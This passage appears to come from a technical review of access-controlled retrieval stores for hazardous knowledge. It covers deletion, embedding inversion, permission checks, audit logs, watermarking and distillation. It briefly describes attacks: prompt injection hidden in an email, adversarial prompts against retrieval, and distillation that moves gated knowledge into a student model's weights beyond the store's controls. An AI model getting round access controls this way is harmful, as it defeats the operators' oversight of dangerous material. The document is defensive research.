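| Collision | extra entries with the same subject but a different answer | about 46% | 7.2% |
| Noise | extra entries that lead to the same answer | about 33% | 13.6% |

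By this measure, almost none of the surviving answers came from the weights. Parametric leakage was 0.11%, or about 14 answers in the whole audit.

For example, the database about countries contains the triple (United States, capital) → Washington, D.C., and the Noise version adds (Government of United States, seat of government) → Washington, D.C. The audit deletes the entry about the capital. When someone then asks for the capital, the model writes a lookup for it, and the search returns the closest remaining entry, the one about the seat of government. The model therefore still answers "Washington, D.C." With retrieval off, it gets the question wrong, so L(f) = 0 and R(f) = 1.

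In the Collision version, the closest remaining entry is (United States, largest city) → New York City, and the model names New York City as the capital. The deletion has worked, but the user gets a wrong answer with no sign that anything is missing. Such an answer could be worse than none for a cleared researcher relying on a store of laboratory documents.

Some of this is due to how the audit's software handled failed searches. The search was meant to reject any match with a similarity below 0.6, but when nothing passed, the software used the closest entry anyway. A gated store's operator would presumably prefer the search to return nothing. Raeesi and Roed leave other thresholds to future work, so it is unclear how much of the 13.6% would remain.

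Results also vary widely around the averages. Three of the twelve custom databases scored about zero even when intact, so we can't infer anything from the model's failures on them after deletion. One of the three is a Noise database, and without it the Noise figure would be about 21% instead of 13.6%. In the Noise database about countries, between 23% and 46% of answers survived deletion, depending on how the question was phrased. The 0.7% for the released database is four answers out of 600.

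The leakage figure of 0.11% is probably too low. An answer counted only if it matched the expected one exactly, and the model seems to have written longer answers with retrieval off. When it completed sentences about countries from the Base version, none of its answers matched exactly, but on average 18% of the words in the correct answers appeared in its output. Common words may explain part of that, but the model probably gave some correct answers inside longer sentences. This would also make the audit easier to reconcile with the 38.5% that Zhao and colleagues measured with the database off.

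Raeesi and Roed conclude that what the system forgets depends mostly on the database administrator. They suggest deleting every entry that is similar enough to the target. That would remove the entry about the seat of government, but it might also unintentionally remove the one about the largest city. Wang and colleagues found much the same trade-off when they removed supporting facts from a model's weights.

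### Facts that other documents give away

Stores of ordinary text have this problem too, and it may be worse there. *MemCut* (2026) covers 456 personal facts in the long-term memories of AI agents, the records a system keeps about a user between conversations. Deleting the entry where the user disclosed a fact made the agent noticeably worse at answering questions about it, but the fact was still recoverable from other entries in 85% to 99% of cases. Searching for related entries and deleting those too left 48% to 86% of the facts recoverable, even though ten well-chosen deletions would have been enough to remove all the known evidence for any one fact.

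These were private facts, but a laboratory method is probably more like them than like the kiln setting. Scientific papers repeat, summarise and correct one another, so deleting one may remove very little.

A store can also create new copies of its contents. Some systems have a model write summaries that combine several documents, and deleting one of the documents leaves the summary in place. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) reports that a single direct question recovered the deleted information for about two thirds of the test profiles with a layered agent memory of this general kind, and for none with a flat memory.

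Allu (2026), in *Lightfoot*, proposes that deleting a document should leave the store identical to one that never held it. Allu reviewed 17 open-source systems that organise documents into a graph of linked facts. Five could delete a document, and none had documentation or tests to show whether the result met this strict standard.

Allu's own system meets this requirement by recording which passage each fact and link came from, and by never letting a model write a description that merges several passages. To delete a document, the system removes its records and recomputes whatever they affected. Removing a tenth of a collection of 11,402 passages took 14 seconds and left a graph identical to one built from only the surviving documents. For the same deletion, another system, LightRAG, needed 3.7 hours and 2,187 calls to a language model because it had to rewrite its merged descriptions.

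An operator of a gated store should probably insist on this standard, which also requires clearing cached copies. But the standard covers only what the store derived from the deleted document. If another document gives the same kiln setting, a store that never held C would still contain that setting.

### What stays on the disk

For each passage, a store keeps a list of numbers d(z), called an embedding. Many embedding databases use soft deletion, which marks an entry as deleted and hides it from searches but leaves the numbers on the disk.

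People who can only search the store will not normally notice the difference. In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) ran 270 deletion trials across five databases, and no deleted record reappeared in the top 40 results of a search that had previously ranked it first. They also argue that a deleted record continues to influence searches, because the results change after its deletion. This is weak evidence, since removing the top result always lets another record into the results.

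Someone who can read the disk, however, may still be able to recover part of a deleted record. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) soft-deleted 500 of 5,000 Wikipedia records from ChromaDB, a widely used database, and found all 500 embeddings still readable in its files. They then used an existing model that turns embeddings back into approximate text. From 98 deleted biographies of real people, it recovered 25.5% of the personal names and 46.4% of the places. Some of these might have been lucky guesses or have come from similar records, so the researchers also tried 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere in the remaining data. They recovered something from nine.

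The method recovered almost nothing from real hospital notes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Protection Is Not One Event*, their survey of protections for RAG systems, that a low score like this may only mean that the inversion model was weak. Recovery from the hospital notes did improve when Chakraborttii and colleagues trained their model on medical text.

Exact numbers seem to be harder to recover. In a set of synthetic patient records, the inversion model recovered about half of the surnames but no dates of birth or record numbers. Someone who stole the tile company's disk after C was deleted might therefore learn that a document about kilns had existed without learning the number 7294. If a document's general idea is dangerous, even a rough reconstruction could be harmful.

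The remedy is to encrypt the embeddings and destroy the key when deleting them. This reduced recovery to zero in Chakraborttii and colleagues' tests, but it works only if the key is gone, and ordinary deletion can leave the key on the disk. The company also has to destroy the text of C, including any backups, because anyone who can read the document doesn't need to recover it from the embeddings.

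Neither encryption at the time of deletion nor rebuilding the index afterwards protects an earlier copy of the disk or Ana's notebook. To find out who might still have the kiln setting after C is deleted, the company has to know who could open C and who did.

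## Per-user gating and audit logs

Who could open document C depends on its permission list and on where the company's software checks that list. Suppose Ben, who may read A and B but not C, asks for the kiln setting. C matches his question best, so a search that ignores permissions will find it. The company can stop it from reaching him at four points:

1. Before the search. The company keeps a separate collection for each group of readers, and the software sends Ben's question only to his group's collection. C is not in it.
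2. Inside the database query. All the documents share one database, but the query asks only for passages whose permission list includes Ben. The database ranks passages from A and B and leaves C out of the ranking.
3. After the search. The database ranks everything and returns C at the top. The software then looks up each returned passage's permission list and drops C before the model receives anything.
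4. On the answer. The model reads C and writes 7294, and a filter has to recognise the number and remove it before Ben sees it.

Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, define the set of documents that a secure search may return as

{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

where D is the store, q the question, u the user, θ the lowest relevance score that counts as a match, and P the permission rule. An ordinary search program applies only the first condition. A document's relevance to Ben's question has no bearing on whether he may read it, and here the most relevant document is the forbidden one.

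*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates separate collections as the strongest isolation, but they involve a lot of copying. The tile company would need three collections, with A in all of them, B in two and C in one, and deleting A would require finding every copy. The same work rates filtering after the search as the weakest of the methods it compares, because the database has already returned the forbidden passage and a single faulty filter would let it through to the model. OpenFGA's *RAG authorization*, a guide to using a permission-checking program, calls filtering after the search the most common method and notes that the model still receives only permitted documents. Both are right, because the filter does protect C, but only as long as it works. A check inside the query avoids that risk because the database never returns C to a user who lacks permission.

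Filtering after the search can also lose permitted documents. If the database returns only its few best matches and Ben may not read any of them, he gets nothing, even if B would have helped. Arceo and Narsing measured this loss with a database that could not check permissions during the search. The system found everything it should have in a store of 100 passages, but only 10% in a store of 1,000, 1% in a store of 10,000 and 0.2% in a store of 50,000. The share fell in exact inverse proportion to the size of the store, which looks more like a result of artificial test data than what would happen in a real library, but a real library would likely lose some documents too.

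A check on the answer comes too late to keep C out of the model's input. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that answer filters don't account for what each recipient is allowed to read.

### What the measurements compare

Liu and colleagues surveyed 118 papers on protecting RAG systems and conclude that late permission checks are far riskier than early ones. They report that retrieving first and filtering afterwards exposed unauthorised context in 86.1% of base queries. Row-level security, a database feature that controls which rows each user may see, cut leakage from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. The 86.1% and 0.2% figures can't be compared because they come from different papers and count different things.

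The 86.1% comes from work by Namboothiri, who argues that a system should determine what a user may read before it chooses which documents to search. According to the survey's appendix, the figure counts forbidden passages that the database retrieved, whether or not they affected an answer. The appendix also gives leak rates of 41.3% and 29.5% for answers, and all of these rates fell to zero when the system checked permissions first. Even the lower rates are hard to reconcile with a working filter, since a model can't repeat a retrieved passage it never received. The systems probably checked permissions badly, or only after the model had read the documents.

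*Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) simulated the mistakes that programmers make when they write permission filters into an application, using 50,000 documents and 20 groups of users. Two of the 1,000 queries (0.2%) leaked when the filter was outside the database, and none leaked when the check was inside it. Chance could easily produce that difference, and the 0.2% depends on how often the simulated mistakes occurred.

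The reasoning behind the check is stronger than the measurement. If the rule belongs to the database table, a programmer can't forget to apply it. But Budigi and Sirigiri's sample query puts the permission condition in the query itself, where a programmer could leave it out.

Arceo and Narsing compared document search with and without a permission check. They wrote 300 synthetic documents for three departments and sent 300 questions from users in one department about another's documents. The search returned at least one forbidden passage for 98% to 100% of the questions without the check, and none with it. The check also worked against 90 prompts designed to trick the system, because the permission rule does not depend on the wording of the prompt. The check added about 19 milliseconds to answers that usually took several seconds.

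One system's database could not check permissions during the search, so the system checked access to the whole collection beforehand and filtered the results afterwards. Filtering after the search can therefore be secure, though the user may miss some useful results. For a store of hazardous documents, it seems sensible to use several checks, as the worked example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* does. That example has a permission check inside the query, a filter after it, and a separate collection for the most restricted class of documents.

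Arceo and Narsing's guarantee holds only if the check runs on the operator's server, where the user's software cannot skip it. The check must also use Ben's identity, because an AI agent searching on his behalf may have wider access than he does. The guarantee does not cover dishonest insiders with server access or anything the model learned in training.

### Wrong labels and learned filters

All these checks rely on correct permission lists. Liu and colleagues tested what happens when some are missing, using 192 documents from Wikipedia and scientific papers. With 12.5% of the labels missing, a system that "fails open", making unlabelled documents available to everyone, let through 12.5% of the documents it should have withheld. A system that "fails closed", withholding unlabelled documents from everyone, let none through, and scores on ordinary questions fell by only about 0.02 on a scale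 from 0 to 1.

A store of hazardous knowledge should fail closed, but this does not help when a document is mislabeled. In the version of the test with mislabeled documents, 12.5% of the forbidden documents got through again.

Stores that link documents to one another need further checks, because a search can start from a permitted passage and follow a link to a forbidden one. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a defence that checks permission at every link. It also warns that access and privacy controls commonly cause some loss of usefulness, speed or search quality.

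Keeping permission lists up to date is tedious, so some developers would like a language model to read a plain description of a user's role and judge what that user may see. *ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 603 spells from the game Dungeons & Dragons, in which each type of character may use only certain spells. Of 389 test questions, the system should have blocked 261 and answered 128. The best of the four models tested was right 85% of the time. A static filter that matched the user's role against tags on each spell was right 91% of the time.

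Judging by their precision and recall figures, the learned filter let through about 9% of the forbidden questions and the static filter about 2%, while each blocked roughly a quarter of the permitted ones. For hazardous knowledge, letting through a forbidden question is the more serious error. Learned filters can also be sensitive to phrasing. In another study that Liu and colleagues cite, a filter for confidential queries caught 99% of them in the main test, but only 74% when the queries did not name the project.

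In some of the static filter's failures, the model answered from knowledge in its weights, because descriptions of the spells are on public web pages. Permission checks on documents cannot prevent this, so the gated-store proposal starts with a model that lacks the knowledge.

### Conversations with more than one reader

If Ana asks about the kiln setting in a conversation she shares with Ben, and the system checks only Ana's permissions, Ben will see 7294 too. Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft describe a similar problem with email. An assistant drafting Alice's reply to Bob searches Alice's files, so the draft may contain information from files Bob can't open. Bob may even cause this deliberately by hiding instructions to the assistant in his message. Bhatt and colleagues require everyone involved in an interaction to have permission to read every document the system retrieves for it.

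Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (not the Liu of the survey), gives this rule a precise form for an assistant that remembers earlier conversations. Let V be the set of people in the conversation and A the set of people allowed to see a stored item. The item may enter the model's input only if

V ⊆ A

or, in words, if everyone present is on the item's permission list. With Ana and Ben present, V is {Ana, Ben} and C's list is {Ana}, so C stays out. If the system can't identify somebody, it uses only public items. A summary that mixes several sources gets only the readers they have in common, so a summary of A and C would be open to Ana alone.

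Liu tested this on 10,000 computer-generated conversation histories. None of the 200,000 inputs the system assembled under the rule contained a forbidden item, while a search that ignored the audience put forbidden items in 82% of its inputs. The rule also made permitted items easier to find, because forbidden ones no longer took up places in the results. The absence of forbidden items mainly shows that the software followed the rule, and it depends on the system knowing who was present.

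The rule makes shared work harder, since Ana can't use C in a meeting that Ben attends. Bhatt and colleagues would let Alice give explicit consent, which is reasonable when the files are her own. But a cleared virologist doesn't own the documents in a provider's gated store, so consent should come from the provider. Also, if Ana uses C to write a shared report and a colleague gives Cara access next month, Cara will see whatever the model wrote unless the company checks the report's sources again.

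### Deciding who is cleared

These systems enforce permissions that someone else has set. Arceo and Narsing assume that the login system identifies users correctly, and Liu doesn't try to defend against forged identities. The tile company knows its employees, but a provider with millions of customers has to find out which of them are virologists and decide which of those virologists to trust.

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposed that experts sort sensitive topics into risk categories, each requiring users to verify a particular credential. In the paper's biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone, a moderate-risk category requires an identity check, and a high-risk category requires a biosafety certificate. The system would refuse by default but tell users which check they need to complete.

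In Wybitul's design, the system classifies the model's answer as the model writes it. A gated store would make classification easier, because experts could read each document carefully and categorize it in advance, and the service would not depend on a classifier to judge every answer. But experts could still disagree about documents that are essential for harmless work and also useful for causing harm. Wybitul acknowledges that some hazardous knowledge may not be separable into safe and unsafe parts.

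Wybitul argues that the burden of verifying users would be acceptable. Existing identity services charge less than $2 per user. Even if every question about pathogens required verification, only an estimated 0.85% of queries would be affected, based on Anthropic's usage data. But the burden would fall on people who may ask such questions all day, and a biosafety certificate will usually take much more time and money than an identity check.

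Some legitimate researchers can't get the certificate because not every country issues one. Wybitul suggests working with regional authorities and approving people by hand in the meantime. That would help, but somebody has to judge each case, and a student or independent researcher may have little evidence to offer. The scheme also links people's names to their questions, which creates a risk of surveillance and leaks.

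A verified certificate is much harder to fake than a chat message saying "I am a virologist", but somebody can borrow or steal a cleared account, and a genuine virologist may have bad intentions. A $2 identity check confirms a name and provides little evidence of what the person plans to do. Wybitul gives these checks the modest purpose of deterring misuse and leaving a trail for investigators.

### Grading data and tools by risk

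The operator also has to decide which documents to restrict. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a policy paper in *Science* by Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), addresses this question for data used to train biological AI models. Their framework, Biosecurity Data Levels, has five tiers. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* explains that each tier covers specific types of pathogen data, based on how much they would probably contribute to dangerous capabilities in a model trained on them. The technical restrictions become stricter as the risk rises.

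Under this framework, most biological data would stay open, and controls would apply only to a narrow band that materially increases the potential for misuse. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed it. The abstract in *Science* suggests that they endorsed a more general call to prevent certain uses of AI, so the number may overstate support for the five tiers. The main reason for acting early, according to Axios, is that nobody can recall high-risk data once it is on the open web.

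The levels could provide categories for a gated store, but they would need some adjustment because they rank data by its value for training. A huge table of measurements might be very useful for training and almost useless to a language model that reads a few pages at a time, while the opposite could be true of a short laboratory protocol. The framework would also need a fast way to grant exceptions during outbreaks, when researchers need pathogen data most urgently and the case for restricting it may be strongest.

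In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes tiered access to these tools based on each tool's level of risk. The report sets out criteria for deciding whether a user is legitimate and practices for verifying users. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes the two proposals as complementary, since one deals with the data and the other with the tools.

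A gated store needs both kinds of judgment, because a document may become more dangerous when a capable model can explain it and connect it to other documents. An operator who replaces the model with a better one should therefore reconsider the documents' categories and who may read them, even if the documents haven't changed.

### What an audit log can prove

NTI argues that managed access also provides a foundation for overseeing how people use a tool. The basic tool for overseeing a gated store is the audit log, which should record who searched, when, the query, and which documents came back, with their version numbers. It should also include refused searches, since a tenth failed attempt by Ben to find the kiln setting may be more interesting than Ana's first successful search. If the store filters after the search, the log should distinguish the passages that the database returned from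 those that the model received, because otherwise any question close to C's subject could look like a leak.

Suppose the log shows that the store supplied C to the model for Ana's account at 10:14 on Tuesday. This entry is good evidence that the model had the kiln setting in its input. It is weaker evidence that the answer contained the setting, because a model doesn't always use the passages it receives, and weaker still that Ana read it, because someone else may have used her account. It is no evidence of what she did next, because the entry would be the same whether she adjusted a kiln or sent the number to a competitor.

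If the log has no such entry for Ben, then no recorded search under his account returned C, but he may still have learned the number some other way.

Even with these limits, the log is useful for revocation. When the company deletes C, it can see which accounts received it and ask their owners to destroy their notes on it. If C were in a model's weights instead, the company could log every question and answer, but it would have no direct record of which answers drew on C. Auditing is therefore an advantage of the store, provided the operator treats the log as a record of delivery.

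An audit log that stores full answers or passages becomes a second copy of the hazardous material, which also needs access controls and deletion. The queries alone could reveal what a researcher is working on. Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and monitoring tools that protect users' privacy, but an investigator will sometimes need to know who made a query. The operator should also keep the log where the store's administrators can't edit it, since one of them might be under investigation.

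### Watermarks and planted documents

The audit log doesn't record what happens to knowledge after it leaves the store, so the owner can only look for signs of it elsewhere. Liu and colleagues reviewed 118 papers, 18 of which deal with detecting the use of a document collection. The most common approach is to plant something in the documents beforehand.

One option is a statistical watermark, which makes certain words, chosen with a secret key, slightly more common in the text. Readers would probably not notice, but the owner can count those words in a suspect system's answers and calculate how likely such a number would be by chance. Another is to plant a document about something that doesn't exist. If the tile company adds a page about an invented glaze, and a competitor's AI system later answers detailed questions about that glaze, the competitor very probably has the company's documents.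 An owner who planted nothing can still question a system and test statistically whether it holds a particular collection.

These methods can work very well until somebody changes the documents or the answers. The table gives three of the results Liu and colleagues collected. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a case where someone used the material higher than one where nobody did, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

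| Detection method | Original result | Result after changes |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning a system, with nothing planted | AUC of 0.989 | AUC of 0.796 after paraphrasing |
| Planted images | AUC of 0.99 | AUC of 0.62 after image filtering |
| Watermarked knowledge base | 100% watermark integrity | 46.67% after the addition of outside knowledge |

These scores also don't measure how often a detector flags an innocent system, which an owner would want to know. The survey reports that one watermark detector began to give false positives when only 20% of the watermarked documents were in the suspect collection. These are false accusations only if the owner claims that the whole collection was taken, since the suspect did have some of the documents.

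A false document planted in a store of laboratory knowledge could mislead the cleared researchers who use it. The operator could hide planted documents from normal searches. They would still expose someone who stole the whole disk, but not a user who copied the store through its search function.

The survey's error rates come from systems that look documents up, so they do not show whether a mark survives when someone trains a student model on the answers. A planted fact might survive, because the student could learn about the invented glaze from those answers just as it would learn the number 7294. But the student will never encounter the glaze if nobody asked about it while collecting the answers.

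A watermark in the wording seems more fragile. It would have to survive when the teacher rewrites the documents as answers, and again when the student generates its own text. But a student trained on very many answers might pick up even a faint preference for certain words. An owner would need to test the watermark on comparable students, with a fixed rate of false accusations, before relying on it. Without such a test, the absence of a mark is poor evidence that a model did not learn from the store.

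### The reader who has permission

Permission checks exist to stop people like Ben. Ana is a harder case, because the system should give her document C. Her permission may allow her to read it but not to pass it on, as with a subscription to a commercial database. Liu and colleagues think legitimate subscribers pose the greatest extraction risk for licensed collections, but only 16 of the 118 papers in the survey model an authorised user. Another 47 model an outsider who can only send queries, and 39 model someone who can add documents to the store.

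A system could block every unauthorised retrieval and still let a user gradually collect everything she is allowed to read. Each question might be reasonable on its own, and only the total would look suspicious. Few experiments would detect this weakness, because 51 of the papers give the attacker a single query and only 11 test an attacker who adapts later questions to earlier answers.

The operator could limit how many documents each account can retrieve in a day, and review accounts that search an unusually large part of the store. But a researcher writing a literature review also reads widely. A strict limit would obstruct the work the store is meant to support, and a patient collector could still gather the documents under a generous one, only more slowly. Preventing the model from copying documents word for word would also help little, since a paraphrase can convey the same hazardous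 knowledge.

A licence can forbid redistribution, and the audit log can help the operator enforce it. That may be enough for a publisher, who can seek compensation for lost sales, but compensation is a poor remedy for the release of hazardous knowledge. The operator therefore has to rely more on choosing the right people and giving each of them only the documents they need. Even then, Ana can save the answers from each session, and a file of her questions and the model's answers can be used to train a student model.

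## How distillation moves retrieved knowledge into weights

Ana's file contains questions and answers but not document C. A student model trained on the file never reads C or searches the store, so none of the store's checks apply to it. Training can still put the kiln setting in the student's weights.

### The training objective

Researchers call it context distillation when only the teacher sees the document. The two models usually start as identical copies. In the notation used earlier for RAG, the objective that Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) give in *Doc-to-LoRA* is

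minimise over θ: E[ KL( p_T(y | x, z) ‖ p_θ(y | x) ) ]

Here x is a question, z is a document and y is a possible answer. The teacher's probability of giving answer y after reading both x and z is p_T(y | x, z), and the teacher's weights stay fixed. The student's probability of giving the same answer after reading only x is p_θ(y | x), where θ stands for the student's weights, the only numbers that training changes. E means an average over the training questions. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

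KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

The sum runs over all possible answers. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and large when an answer is likely under the teacher but very unlikely under the student. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A real question has too many possible answers to sum over, so the training program compares the two models one token at a time and averages the results.

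Only the teacher receives the document z. If training succeeds, the student answers x as though it had z, and nobody needs to supply z again. This is a problem for a gated store because all of the store's restrictions apply to z.

### The kiln setting, worked through

Suppose the question asks for the kiln setting, and there are only two possible answers, 7294 and anything else. The teacher has C in its input and gives 7294 a probability of 0.90. The student gives it 0.001, which is generous for a blind guess. The divergence is

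0.90 · ln(0.90 / 0.001) + 0.10 · ln(0.10 / 0.999) ≈ 6.12 − 0.23 ≈ 5.9 nats

Training reduces this divergence by changing the student's logits, the raw scores from which it computes each answer's probability. The gradient on a logit is the rate at which the divergence changes as that logit rises. *From Lookups to Lessons* derives the general result that this gradient equals the student's probability minus the target probability, which here is 0.001 − 0.90 ≈ −0.90. The minus sign means that raising the logit for 7294 lowers the divergence, so training raises that logit. The gradient can never go below −1, so the upward push on this logit is close to the strongest possible.

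If each training step moved the two logits directly by the size of their gradients, the student's probability of answering 7294 would go from 0.001 to 0.006, then 0.035, 0.17, 0.47 and 0.68. Real training is slower because it changes weights that also affect every other answer. Even in this idealised case, the student almost never gives the number after one step and needs five before it usually does. The gradient shrinks to zero as the student approaches the teacher's 0.90, so the student also acquires the teacher's uncertainty.

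Ana's file contains written answers but no probabilities. Training on the answers alone gives the same gradient on average as training on the teacher's probabilities, with more noise. Suppose the teacher writes 7294 in nine answers out of ten, and the student treats each written answer as certainly right. The gradient is 0.001 − 1 for nine of the answers and 0.001 − 0 for the tenth, which averages −0.90 again.

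*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of the noise by training on the same synthetic conversations with and without the teacher's probabilities. Using the probabilities raised accuracy on a medical benchmark by 3.7 points and a translation score from 24.9 to 33.5. A provider that hides its model's probabilities from customers will make distillation less efficient but will not prevent it.

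### Who writes the training text

So far the teacher has written the answers, which researchers call off-policy training. A known weakness of this method is that in use, the student continues its own text rather than the teacher's, and may produce sentences that the training answers never contained. On-policy training avoids this by having the student write the answers. At each token, the training program gives the teacher the document and the student's text so far, then compares the two models' predictions for the next token.

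This can teach the kiln setting even though a student that hasn't learned the number will hardly ever write it, because the comparison covers every possible next token, including those the student didn't choose. Suppose the model writes numbers one digit at a time and the student answers "The setting is 5310". Just before the 5, the teacher gives a high probability to 7, so training makes the student more likely to write 7 there. After the 5, the number is already wrong, so the teacher's predictions give little useful information about the remaining digits. Once the student has learned to start with 7, it reaches the position where the teacher can correct the next digit.

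The direction of the divergence also affects the size of the gradient. Some on-policy methods use KL(student ‖ teacher), which weights each answer by the student's own probability. In the two-answer example, this shrinks the gradient on the right answer from about −0.90 to about −0.009, because the student gives that answer almost no probability. The reduction is much smaller when the student writes the answer one digit at a time. If the student gives every first digit equal probability, the 7 has a probability of 0.1, and the gradient shrinks only from about −0.80 to about −0.40.

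Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*, found that the on-policy signal fades within an answer. On chemistry questions, the average disagreement between teacher and student was 3.3 times as large in the first quarter of an answer as in the last. The student drifts into general remarks that the document barely covers, so the teacher's predictions stay close to the student's. In their method, the student generates each token unless the two models' predictions differ by more than a set amount, in which case the teacher generates it. The method came within 1.4 points of on-policy accuracy on three tasks, while training on 38% to 69% fewer tokens.

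One of those tasks is a fair stand-in for document C. It uses a synthetic internal memo from an invented company, so the facts cannot have been in the model's earlier training data. On the memo, ordinary off-policy training scored close to the new method, which was only 1.35 points behind on-policy training. The more elaborate methods helped more on the Wikipedia and chemistry tasks and did less damage to the model's other abilities. But for recalling facts from one private document, off-policy training works nearly as well, and it is the only one of these methods that needs nothing beyond a file like Ana's.

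A provider could also move knowledge into weights unintentionally. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses on-policy distillation to improve a model using records of its own use. The models played two text-based games without being told the rules, then used the records of play to write lessons that might help in other games. Training then brought the play of a student without these lessons in its input into line with that of a teacher that had them. The provider can repeat the cycle after each release without human labelling or access to the user's computer.

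The games are harmless, but a provider could apply the same procedure to sessions with a gated store. The lessons from Ana's sessions could then include 7294, and the next version of the model, which Ben also uses, would learn the number.

### Masked passages and unmasked answers

Developers who train a model to use search tools also start from records of whole sessions. Each record holds the user's question, the model's searches, the passages they returned, and the model's answer. Developers usually mask the passages (leave them out of the loss) because software supplied them and the model doesn't need to learn to write them. The formula is the one Zhao and colleagues used for looked-up values, with mₜ set to 0 for each passage token and 1 for each token the model wrote.

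Training never rewards the model for predicting the text of C, but this does not keep the information in C out of training. The mask depends on who supplied a token, regardless of its content, so mₜ is 1 for the digits the model wrote in its answer, "Set the kiln to 7294".

How much the student memorises from the unmasked digits depends on whether the passage, C, is still in its input. If it is, the student already gives 7294 a probability of about 0.90. Treating the written answer as certain then produces a gradient of only −0.10, and the easiest way to reduce the loss is to copy from the passage more reliably. If somebody has removed the passage, perhaps to shorten the records, the same digits produce a gradient of about −0.999. With nothing to copy from, the student can reduce the loss only by storing the number in its weights.

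Masking a passage and deleting it both keep it out of the loss, but deleting it turns ordinary training in tool use into context distillation. This can also happen within a single record. In a long session, software may drop old passages from the input to make room, while the number still appears in a later search query, in the model's notes or in a reply ten turns later. The model wrote all of these, so the mask doesn't cover them.

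### How much passes into the weights

The experiments in this section used encyclopedia articles, news, company documents, exam questions and medical texts. None used hazardous knowledge or a proxy for it.

Charakorn and colleagues ran the test closest to the kiln setting. They hid a sentence such as "The special magic number is 0042" in a long stretch of irrelevant text, then asked a model for the number when it no longer had the text. In their method, a second network reads a document once and generates an adapter, a small set of add-on weights for the main model. With the adapter attached, the main model gave the right four digits almost every time for texts of up to about 40,000 tokens, five times the length it could read directly. The researchers had trained this version of the second network on exactly this kind of puzzle, so the result shows what is possible under favourable conditions.

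For SQuAD, a standard reading comprehension test, Charakorn and colleagues used a version trained on general English text. With only the adapter, the main model reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its input. Making an adapter took less than a second.

While a model reads, it keeps intermediate results for the text so far in a working memory called a KV cache. Eyuboglu and colleagues train a much smaller cache for each document, called a cartridge, and leave the model's weights unchanged. They load the cartridge when someone asks about that document. They generate the training data by having the model converse with itself about short sections of the text. On documents of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens, answers using cartridges were as good as answers using the full text, and cartridges used 38.6 times less memory on average. Training one for a model with 8 billion weights took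 about half an hour on a machine with eight processors.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, use no questions. They cut each document at several points between sentences. The teacher reads all the text before the cut, the student reads none of it, and both predict the next sentence. To match the teacher, the student has to learn the content of the earlier text.

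Training Qwen2.5-7B this way on 5,000 synthetic news reports that contradicted what the model knew raised its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the new facts from 15.5% to 44.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning, held to the same limit on damage to other skills, reached 36.3%. On a set of biomedical documents, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 81.7%, or about 24 more correct answers out of 209.

These results compare a student with the same model before distillation, or with a model given exactly the right text. A model using a gated store has to find the text first, so search is the more relevant comparison, and two works from 2026 include it.

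*From Lookups to Lessons* keeps the weights of its main model, Mistral-7B, frozen and adds a component called ResMem, which has about 1.5 billion weights. ResMem learns a correction to the main model's logits from a teacher that reads English Wikipedia passages found by keyword search. The evaluation uses 38,627 questions from five public datasets and measures F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

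In *RING*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2026) used about 170,000 Chinese news documents and their English translations. The documents date from June and July 2025, later than anything in the training data of the Qwen3 models they used. They added a separate set of weights to the model and trained those weights mostly on the documents themselves rather than on a teacher's answers. Further training taught the model to write out the relevant passage from memory before answering. The passage itself counts towards the loss, whereas masking would exclude it.

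| Test | Before training, no search | After training, no search | Untrained model with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResMem, mean F1 on five question sets | 32.83 | 34.48 | 29.55 |
| RING, 8 billion weights, English news | 6.75% | 35.08% | 39.51% |
| RING, 8 billion weights, Chinese news | 7.15% | 32.36% | 41.05% |
| RING, 14 billion weights, English news | 7.26% | 41.19% | 38.26% |
| RING, 14 billion weights, Chinese news | 7.73% | 37.92% | 39.82% |

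The ResMem row is weak evidence in both directions. A gain of 1.65 points is small, and a model like Mistral had probably learned a good deal of Wikipedia already. ResMem also beat a search system that made the main model worse. Most of the loss from search came from one set, where F1 fell from 30.77 to 16.76. The search system could write answers of up to 64 tokens and the others at most 12, which may explain part of the fall, since F1 penalises extra words. On multi-step questions, where search did help, ResMem and search both scored 26.3.

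The news results are more informative, because the untrained models knew almost none of the answers. Search was better in three of the four comparisons. The fourth is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search system scored lower with the larger model than with the smaller one, which better engineering might have fixed. But for a gated store, it hardly matters which method scores higher. A student that goes from 7% to 35% with no documents has learned a great deal, and deleting documents from the store can't remove that knowledge from its weights.

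The student also began answering much sooner, after 0.40 seconds compared with 4.05 seconds for the best search system with the smaller model. Providers therefore have a commercial reason to distil, even if they have no wish to escape a store's controls. Xu and colleagues warn that putting knowledge in the weights may make specific information harder to audit, trace or remove than it is with an external search.

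### What governs the transfer

The range of training questions seems to matter most. In a test on 100 SQuAD passages, Charakorn and colleagues distilled each passage using different numbers of questions generated by another model. Scores are relative to those of a model with the passage in its input.

| Training for each passage | Relative score | Time per passage |
|---|---|---|
| 20 invented questions | 0.506 | about 2 minutes |
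| 50 invented questions | 0.601 | about 5 minutes |
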